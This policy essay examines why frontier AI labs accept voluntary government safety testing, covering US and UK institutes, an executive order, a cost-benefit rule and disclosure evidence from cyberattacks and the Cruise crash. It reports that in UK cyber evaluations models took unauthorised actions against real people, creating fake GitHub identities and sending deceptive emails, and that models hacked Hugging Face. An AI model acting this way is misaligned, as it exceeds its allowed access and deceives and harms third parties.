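# Why frontier AI labs accept government safety testing: reputation, liability and the threat of regulation

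## What does government testing of AI models involve, and what does it cost a lab?

In government testing of AI models, a public body checks, usually before release, whether a new model could help someone cause serious harm and whether the developer's protections against misuse hold up. The tests cover the most capable general-purpose models, which come from a small group of companies called frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two lead offices are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

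Neither office can force a lab to hand over a model, but labs have done so since 2024. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier argued in May 2026 that labs do this out of self-interest, because a short voluntary test is less of a burden than the alternatives. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly how burdensome a test is, which depends on what the testers do, how long they take and what powers back them.

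### What evaluators look for, and with what access

CAISI's evaluators test whether models are skilled at offensive hacking and can help develop weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The main worry about weapons is that a model might give an attacker the expert guidance they lack to make biological or chemical ones. Much of the knowledge needed to judge this risk is outside the Commerce Department, so CAISI convenes an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says its members include experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency.

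A typical cyber evaluation gives the model a target and records how far it gets. OpenAI runs such tests itself, and reports in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that its new flagship model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. Government evaluators also test how far a model can get, and their agreements with the labs let them do so in classified settings.

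Government evaluators also often work with a different version of the model from the one the public gets. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of May 2026, notes that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are measures the lab adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests, ran classifiers (programs that check the output as the model produces it and can halt it), and reviewed accounts whose activity looked suspicious. When a model refuses a request, an evaluator learns that the safeguards work on that wording, but very little about what the model can do. Testing only the protected version would miss real dangers, because users find phrasings that get past safeguards and a thief who copied the model could remove them.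 Evaluators can use the version without safeguards to measure the model's abilities, and the protected version to see how much of that ability an attacker could reach.

This method can itself cause harm. In July 2026 UK AISI ran cyber evaluations with key safety classifiers off and internet access on. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and began building tighter network controls. A lab that submits a model for government testing therefore risks being publicly linked to the kind of incident the test is meant to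 prevent.

### From Bletchley to the 2026 agreements

The practice began in Britain, where the government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A group of governments and leading labs there backed the idea that states should help test new models before and after release. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute at the same time and renamed it in February 2025. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute under President Biden, which announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not provide for publishing results or cover every frontier lab (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

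The US institute, which became CAISI under President Trump in June 2025, kept testing models, although observers had expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The two older agreements had been renegotiated and remained in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

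CAISI is a small office with a weak political position. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding for the year at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times that and more than three times the staff. The White House removed one CAISI director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In June, administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter included in his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CAISI's smaller budget and staff may show in its results. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic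 published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and, by Transformer's count, none from CAISI.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. A good part of its three pages concerns the defence of government computer networks. Section 3, the part that matters to the labs, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, for the cyber abilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order does not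 mention biological or chemical weapons, or CAISI, and it gives NIST only a consulting role.

The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

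Under the order, the 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as a period before public release. The public launch may come later, and the order doesn't limit how much later.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This limit applies only to Section 3, and Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Although the order calls for "appropriate" protection of a lab's confidential information and intellectual property, a lab whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order and would have to rely on some other law or the terms of its own agreement.

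The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*) and went through it with companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended, and according to Nolan, those present agreed to the arrangement. Only participating companies can see the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

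The public knows about the framework's contents through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but that it does not clearly define those abilities or risks. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible. Various administration officials, rather than a single office, will conduct the reviews.

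The NSA has taken a leading part in testing. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in late August that the agency's deputy director declined to name the participating companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. A lab has reason to share that worry, since it cannot check the threshold the agency applies to its model.

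### What the testers cannot do

CAISI and UK AISI have little formal power. They cannot block a release, and they cannot compel a lab to give them access or fix what they find. The order adds none of these powers in the United States. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the labs has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Proposals in Congress would change some of this, but none was law by the autumn.

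Other parts of government are less constrained, as events in June 2026 showed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company then disabled them for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

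The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied. The White House cleared the wider launch after technical testing and talks with the company's executives, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

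CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision to block it, which came out of a contest among senior officials and advisers. A lab that had refused all testing would have been just as exposed to export controls. Agreeing to be tested therefore adds little to the threat of a block.

### What a lab risks by agreeing

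Delay is the easiest burden to measure, though few figures are available. The order caps early government access at 30 days. The law firm Skadden's memo *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this period. OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June and opened the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July. If a lab gave the government the full 30 days and then spent as long with trusted partners as OpenAI did, its model would reach the public 43 days after the government received it.

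Testing probably costs a lab less in ordinary cases than it did with GPT-5.6, when the government wanted a restricted launch as well as a test. Even then, OpenAI could still serve its chosen partners in the meantime. NIST did not say how long CAISI's 40 or more evaluations took. But the framework calls for models that are nearly ready to launch, so a lab has little other work left to do while it waits.

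Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30-day review, which could make the review much more burdensome for a lab. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own staff, who use unreleased models in their daily work. If so, the lab would lose a working tool for a month as well as some sales. But the word could equally refer to government employees, and we can't tell which without the text.

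The second risk is the loss of secrets. A model is most dangerous with its safeguards removed, and each additional place that holds or can access a copy is another place it could be stolen from. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details gathered in federal systems could attract attackers, and that companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of their own adversarial testing. The framework reportedly addresses part of this risk with high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model. These measures help protect against theft, but officials from several agencies will still learn how the model works.

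Staff time is harder to estimate, because neither NIST's announcement nor the order includes a figure for it. Lab staff must prepare the special version, answer the evaluators' questions and fix the problems they find. This work is probably small compared with a lab's own testing. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6's safeguards alone, and CAISI, with about $15 million a year, cannot create much extra work.

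An adverse finding has lasting consequences for a lab, which can no longer claim that nobody knew its model could do something dangerous. Later sections discuss how this affects the lab's position in court. An American finding may stay inside the government while CAISI's reports are on hold, whereas UK AISI published its count of unauthorised actions and named both models. Under the order, agencies share their classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials could know something about a model that its developer does not.

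Labs have been most open about the risk of precedent. Each time a lab complies, officials have more reason to expect the same from the next model. When OpenAI accepted the limited launch of GPT-5.6, it said "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The law firm Skadden told clients that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

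The burden also falls unevenly, because developers of open models have no 30-day window to observe and can use the time to catch up. But Nolan found that some of those developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". If they are right, the large closed labs gain a commercial advantage that offsets some of the delay.

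## Why might a lab gain by agreeing to be tested?

Ball and Frazier were responding to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not plan to release to the public. The model had turned out to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials. In June, after several weeks of work with the first partners and the US government, Anthropic announced in *Expanding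 Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get access.

A government test supported Anthropic against claims that its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview was a publicity stunt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at an attack that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

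### What Ball and Frazier argued

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) appeared on the legal site Lawfare on 5 May. Ball was then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had advised the Trump White House on AI. Frazier directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. Six weeks later, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team working on its policy and internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). He did not work for a lab when the article came out, but OpenAI is one of the companies whose motives it describes.

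At the time, the White House was considering a review system for new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported the day before that officials were also discussing a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government. Ball and Frazier doubted that the president could lawfully force labs to take part. They dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 because courts would probably reject the readings that such an order needed. They gave more attention to the Defense Production Act because President Biden had relied on it in 2023 to require testing of AI models, in an order that Trump rescinded in 2025. That act lets the government put its own contracts first, subsidise the production of critical materials and collect information from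 companies. The power to collect information comes closest to supporting mandatory testing, but officials normally use it to inspect books and records for weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier concluded that forcing a company to hand over a model did not fit this power.

A voluntary scheme would avoid the legal problem. Under one proposal, labs would give CAISI any model with "materially new capabilities" two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found that the model threatened critical infrastructure, it would tell CISA, whose director could then use an emergency fund to help local governments and companies check and protect their networks. The leading labs were already sending models to CAISI, so the extra burden would be small.

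Ball and Frazier think labs would accept testing because none of them wants to see the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". In their main example, a lab releases a model with notable hacking skills a few days before the November election. Politicians then allege that someone used it to attack state and local election systems, and nobody can easily disprove it. The press blames the model, and the losers contest the result. They think such headlines would be far less likely if a short test before release were standard practice.

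They also argue that volunteering gives labs their best chance of avoiding compulsory testing. But they say CISA would have to protect what labs share as carefully as it protects private security researchers' reports of software flaws. Otherwise labs would conclude that cooperating leads to leaks.

Their legal analysis weakens this last argument, because labs have less reason to volunteer to avoid a presidential order for mandatory testing if courts would strike it down. The threat is more credible if it comes from Congress, or if fighting an unlawful order is expensive. A mandate was being discussed that week. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett on 6 May as wanting models released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

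The government could also use export controls, a power that Ball and Frazier did not discuss. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 when it moved against Anthropic on 12 June. That act allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter to Anthropic covered even the company's own foreign employees. Although such a letter cannot compel a test, it can take a model off the market, so a lab that fears one has a strong reason to accept whatever test officials propose. Two weeks later Ball wrote, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that the supposedly voluntary programme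 had become a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

### A decision rule

Ball and Frazier give no formula and no figures, but their argument amounts to a comparison of costs. A lab agrees to be tested when

C < p0·Lu − p1·Lf + (r0 − r1)·M

An "incident" here is a harmful event that the public, officials or a court blame on the lab's model. The values below are invented only to show how the rule works.

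| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of testing to the lab | $40 million |
| p0 | Chance of an incident without testing | 2% |
| p1 | Chance of an incident with testing | 1.8% |
| Lu | Loss from an incident if the lab had not reported the danger | $5 billion |
| Lf | Loss from an incident if the lab had reported it | $3 billion |
| r0 | Chance of a mandatory regime if the lab does not volunteer | 30% |
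| r1 | Chance of a mandatory regime if it does | 28% |
| M | Cost of a mandatory regime to the lab | $1 billion |

Testing reduces the lab's expected loss from an incident from $100 million (a 2% chance of losing $5 billion) to $54 million (a 1.8% chance of losing $3 billion), a saving of $46 million. Volunteering also cuts the chance of a mandatory regime by two percentage points, which is worth another $20 million. The total gain is $66 million against a cost of $40 million, so the lab agrees.

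Only $10 million of this gain comes from making an incident less likely. Another $36 million comes from reducing the lab's loss if an incident happens anyway, because the lab can show that it reported the danger. Different figures would give a different split, but Ball and Frazier also base most of their case on the likely headlines.

Now suppose a court treats the test record as proof that the lab knew what its model could do, which raises Lf to $6 billion. The expected loss with testing becomes $108 million, more than the expected loss without it. The total gain falls to $12 million, and the lab refuses. It would refuse at any Lf above about $4.4 billion. With these numbers, the test is worth its cost only if having reported the danger cuts the lab's loss by more than a tenth.

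Volunteering could also make a mandatory regime more likely. According to an article on Just Security, the June executive order disclaims any licensing scheme but "builds the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need", including a government benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities. Ball made a similar complaint when Trump signed the order. If taking part raised the chance of a mandate from 30% to 33%, the $20 million benefit would become a $30 million loss. The total gain would fall to $16 million, and the lab would again refuse.

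The size of M depends on which mandatory regime the lab expects. Hassett's comparison with drug approval suggests long delays and a real chance of rejection. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would be far milder. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. A lab that expected a law like that would have little reason to make concessions to avoid it.

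C depends heavily on how long the test takes. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials pushed to cut the 90 days in the draft order to 14, close to the two or three weeks Ball and Frazier had suggested. The Trump adviser David Sacks, who had lobbied against the draft, called the eventual cut to 30 days a "game changer" because labs could comply without delaying releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* (2026), thought 90 days was longer than an entire product cycle. If the test fits into the weeks a lab already spends preparing for launch, C could be very small.

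### When would a lab get the blame?

The reputational part of the argument assumes that the lab knew of the danger and that people notice the harm and can trace it to the lab's model.

Labs usually know about their models' hacking skills, and Ball and Frazier point out that they often learn of them weeks or months before the organisations that have to defend against attacks. But a lab can report a danger without submitting to a government test. Anthropic made Mythos's abilities public, so nobody could later accuse it of hiding them. In the worked example, a lab that published its own findings might keep much of the $36 million without paying for a test. A test adds outside confirmation, which mattered for Mythos because sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

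Tracing an attack to one model is harder. Ball and Frazier mention that OpenAI soon had a model with similar skills. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026) reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the UK institute's forecast, which already put the doubling time for cyber abilities at 4.7 months. When several models can carry out the same attack, victims may never learn which one the attacker used, and each lab can say it was another lab's model.

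The politicians in the election example avoid this difficulty because they only need to make an accusation, while a plaintiff has to prove in court that a particular model contributed to the harm. Suspicion can be enough for a damaging headline, so the reputational threat is broader than the legal one, and testing is a weaker defence against it. If CAISI had tested the model and found it dangerous, the same politicians could ask why the lab released it after a federal warning.

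Some incidents meet all three conditions. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026, and Anthropic then confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models (Fortune's *Baffling* (2026)). These confirmations made it clear whose models were responsible, which a criminal using a stolen copy or a false account would try to hide.

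Testing before release also misses some dangers that people might blame a lab for. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, lists theft of the model, misuse by the lab's own staff, and harmful behaviour by a model the lab uses internally. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, still thinks testing before release is likely to be necessary. But if many incidents start in these ways, p1 will be close to p0 however good the tests are.

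Ball and Frazier's plan to warn defenders could reduce the danger from public release, but it faces a legal obstacle. To use the extra powers, CISA's director must find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a model with strong hacking skills would probably count as significant. It is less clear that it would count as specific, since nobody can tell from a launch date who will attack which network. Defenders would also have only two or three weeks. Ball later asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make models safer, but he was criticising a classified process run by the NSA. He and Frazier had proposed tests by CAISI with published methods.

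It is also hard to say how likely a serious incident is. Ball and Frazier expect widespread economic harm if even a couple of dozen bad actors had a model like Mythos. The UK institute's results show only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### Refusing when every rival agrees

If no lab submits its models, a headline about one lab bypassing federal testing makes little sense. Once every rival takes part, a lab that refuses stands out, and customers, journalists and members of Congress will ask what it is hiding. This increases its loss after an incident, Lu, say from $5 billion to $7 billion. Even in the pessimistic case, where the test record pushes Lf up to $6 billion, the gain from agreeing then rises from $12 million to $52 million. The lab now agrees, although the test is no cheaper and no better at preventing attacks.

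Other parts of the rule shift in the same direction. A delay hurts a lab less when its competitors also have to wait, so C falls. If many labs refuse, one more refusal barely affects the chance of a mandatory regime, but a lone refusal by a leading lab could convince officials that the voluntary scheme has failed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, when nobody else had, so their agreements are better evidence than the later ones that labs see a benefit in testing. Nolan reported that by August 2026 all the companies at the White House meeting had accepted the framework, so a refusal would have been conspicuous.

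By then, refusing might also have provoked the government. Mowshowitz predicted in June that every plausible frontier lab would take part, and wrote "good luck dealing with the consequences if you tell the President no". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to all future frontier models. Even a slight risk of this kind could change a lab's decision. In the pessimistic case with Lu at its original $5 billion, the gain falls $28 million short of the cost. If refusing added a 1% chance of a block that cost the lab $3 billion, agreeing would avoid an expected loss of $30 million, which would be enough to make the lab agree.

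A lab would only reason this way if it believed that cooperating made a block less likely. Anthropic's experience gives limited support for that belief, since the government's order led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though it had been working with CAISI. Still, it is hard to tell from agreements made after 12 June 2026 whether labs were protecting their reputations or avoiding punishment. Earlier agreements are more informative because the government had not yet taken any lab's model off the market.

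### What the evidence would have to show

For reputation to explain the labs' behaviour, companies that concealed a known danger must lose clearly more after an accident than companies that disclosed one and had a similar accident. A large fall in share price after a scandal is not enough to show this, because the argument depends on the difference between the two losses. A record of government testing must also lower what a lab has to pay in court, or at least not raise it by more than the reputational benefit.

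The claim that labs volunteer for testing to avoid regulation requires evidence that voluntary schemes delayed or weakened mandatory ones that lawmakers would otherwise have passed, and that labs wanted this result. A lab that sincerely asks for mandatory testing either expects it to be a small burden or sees some advantage in binding its rivals. In either case, avoiding a mandate is a poor explanation for why it volunteered.

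The labs' conduct can also test Ball and Frazier's explanation. If labs are weighing the downsides as Ball and Frazier suppose, they should cooperate when a safety test is short and cut corners when it threatens an important launch. A lab that kept its commitments even when doing so seriously hurt it would need some further motive. A refusal would also be useful evidence, especially if the lab later had a serious incident, because it would show whether the headline Ball and Frazier imagined appears and how much it harms the lab.

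## How much does a company lose when it knew of a danger and did not report it?

When a product injures people, the company pays compensation, repairs the product and loses customers, even if it had fully disclosed the danger. Ball and Frazier's argument depends on how much more the company loses if it knew of the danger and did not report it, which is $2 billion in the worked example.

Failing to report a known danger can add to a company's losses. Customers may stop believing its other safety claims, and investors may suspect that it is hiding more. Employees may leave, or managers may lose their jobs. Regulators depend on companies for much of their information, so they may fine the company for not reporting the danger or withdraw a permit. An insurer may charge more, or refuse a claim if the company hid a known danger when it bought the policy.

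Most of the evidence from other industries concerns companies that kept quiet after something went wrong, such as a cyberattack or a crash. A lab that releases a model it knows to be dangerous keeps quiet about the danger before anyone is hurt. The public would probably judge this more harshly, but examples are harder to find.

### Cyberattacks that companies disclosed or hid

Researchers usually measure losses like these with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and then calculate how far the shares departed from that pattern when the news came out:

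abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If the market falls 1% and a stock that normally tracks it falls 3%, the stock's abnormal return is −2%. Researchers add up these daily returns over a set window, often three days. A short window makes it less likely that other news explains the fall, but it can miss damage that takes months to appear.

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared hidden and disclosed cyberattacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarised the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The figures below show the average fall in a company's market value.

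| | Three days after the news | One month after |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed the attack immediately | 0.3% | 0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered the attack | 1.5% | 3.56% |

Shareholders lost about five times as much when outsiders discovered an attack as when the company disclosed it. After a month, the difference in losses was 2.84 percentage points, or $2.84 billion for a company worth $100 billion.

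At least part of this loss reflects the severity of the attacks rather than a penalty for hiding them, because the companies chose which attacks to hide and hid the worse ones. The researchers checked this against the companies' own damage estimates and a severity index based on the type of data, the number of stolen records and the source of the breach. A severe attack would have hurt the share price even if the company had announced it at once. The researchers treat the larger fall mainly as a sign of greater damage.

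But concealment would matter even if it explained only a small part of the gap. In the worked example, the lab agreed to a test if reporting the danger cut its loss by about 11%. In the cyberattack data, the loss after a month was 80% smaller when the company had disclosed. If concealment explained only a seventh of that difference and severity explained the rest, the lab would still agree, but only just.

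The same figures show why a company might stay silent. If both averages applied to a single attack, the company would lose 0.72% for certain by disclosing it, and 3.56% if it hid the attack and outsiders found out. A company that cared only about its share price would therefore hide any attack with less than a 20% chance of discovery. The researchers estimate that managers disclose when there is a 40% chance that investors already believe an attack has happened. Listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the period, while Verizon said in 2015 that the American private sector had suffered more than 20,000 data breaches. Many of those breaches were presumably too small to report, or hit companies with no public shareholders.

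The threat of lawsuits can encourage companies either to hide attacks or to disclose them. Amir, Levi and Livne think it is probably the main reason for hiding attacks, because lawsuits follow almost automatically once a company discloses one. Yet companies in high-tech industries, which face a high risk of litigation, were more likely to disclose. The researchers think this is because the risk also makes withholding information more expensive.

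Other studies suggest that a cyberattack usually causes modest losses. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) identified attacks on listed firms from news headlines between 2012 and 2022, and found three-day losses about as large as those in earlier research. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, found that the market reacts only briefly to a company's first hack, although the hack affects the company's policies for up to five years. A manager who looked only at the share price might therefore think the danger had passed within days.

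*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) tracks companies' share prices until five trading days after they report a serious incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Studies based on these filings leave out attacks that companies never reported, so they can't measure what hiding one costs.

Prosecutors can impose a much larger loss than these averages suggest. General Motors admitted that it had failed to tell customers and its US regulator about a dangerous defect in its cars, and in 2015 it agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. This case is closer to what an AI lab might fear, because the danger was in the product and the company had a duty to report it. But the defect also killed people, and prosecutors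 might have settled for less if it had not.

### AI failures and investors

Few researchers have applied these methods to AI. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21.04% at five American financial companies, and a loss of 0.13% over three days for the wider financial industry. One very bad case could produce most of the five-company average, so it is weak evidence about what a typical incident costs. Neither study compares companies that hid a problem with companies that reported it.

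Companies also leave many AI harms out of their warnings to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matches 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered half of the matched incidents, almost always because the company had already disclosed that type of risk. They covered system failures far more often than harms to society. The researchers conclude that disclosure catches up with incidents only where someone can hold the company to account. This fits the self-interest explanation but also limits it, because a company that answers to nobody has little reason to report a danger. The researchers leave it to future work to determine whether the incidents missing from the filings cost the companies anything.

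Investors seem to pay attention to a narrow range of AI risks. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether shares sensitive to news about a type of AI risk earn a different return. It finds consistent evidence of this only for misinformation. Even that result may have little to do with fear of harm, because heavy coverage of misinformation tended to coincide with more attention from policymakers and clearer regulation. The study offers little evidence that investors would punish a lab for an unreported hacking or weapons capability.

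### What happened to Cruise

Cruise was a self-driving taxi company that General Motors controlled. Its handling of one crash is unusually well documented because the law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the resulting report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the regulators that had accused it of withholding information.

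On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging by the next morning, before the company briefed its regulators. Staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably kept officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. That afternoon the video played without trouble for the city's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the movement and asked about it.

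Cruise's written reports to NHTSA, sent one day and ten days after the crash, also left out the dragging. Luu, in notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, points out that a paralegal submitted the ten-day report and that nobody had told the paralegal to mention the dragging. At 6:45 on the first morning, senior leaders had discussed whether to correct the company's press statement or share the full video with journalists, and decided to do neither. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October.

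The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. In December it announced that it was cutting 24% of its staff, and its chief executive and several other leaders left. General Motors cut Cruise's annual budget by about $1 billion. An outside estimate of Cruise's share price fell from $24.27 to $11.80 in one quarter (Bensinger, 2024, *GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes*).

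The official penalties were small by comparison. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise agreed to pay the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the commission asked why it should not pay the higher figure. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports and required it to meet regularly with the agency and provide safety data for at least two years.

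Cruise also faced a criminal charge. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence the investigation. It paid $500,000 under a three-year agreement that let prosecutors revive the charge if it broke the terms. The admission is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that the evidence did not show that anyone meant to mislead regulators and blamed poor leadership, poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials.

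### Was it the crash or the silence?

The three penalties for failing to report add up to about $2.1 million. Mathews (2024), in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*, put the settlement with the injured woman at between $8 million and $12 million. If the formal penalties were the whole cost of withholding information, Cruise would have lost much more from the injury than from withholding information about it.

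The permits Cruise lost were worth far more than either amount. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists both the performance of the vehicles and the misrepresentation of safety information as grounds for the suspension. The DMV also gave Cruise eight requirements to meet before it would consider restoring a permit. Five concerned the car's behaviour and the company's safety procedures, and three concerned information, including an explanation of why Cruise had not shared complete data at first.

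The car's behaviour would probably have caused Cruise serious trouble even if the company had reported everything. The car could not tell that a person was underneath it, so the recall would have been necessary anyway. NHTSA's investigation also covered three other incidents involving pedestrians.

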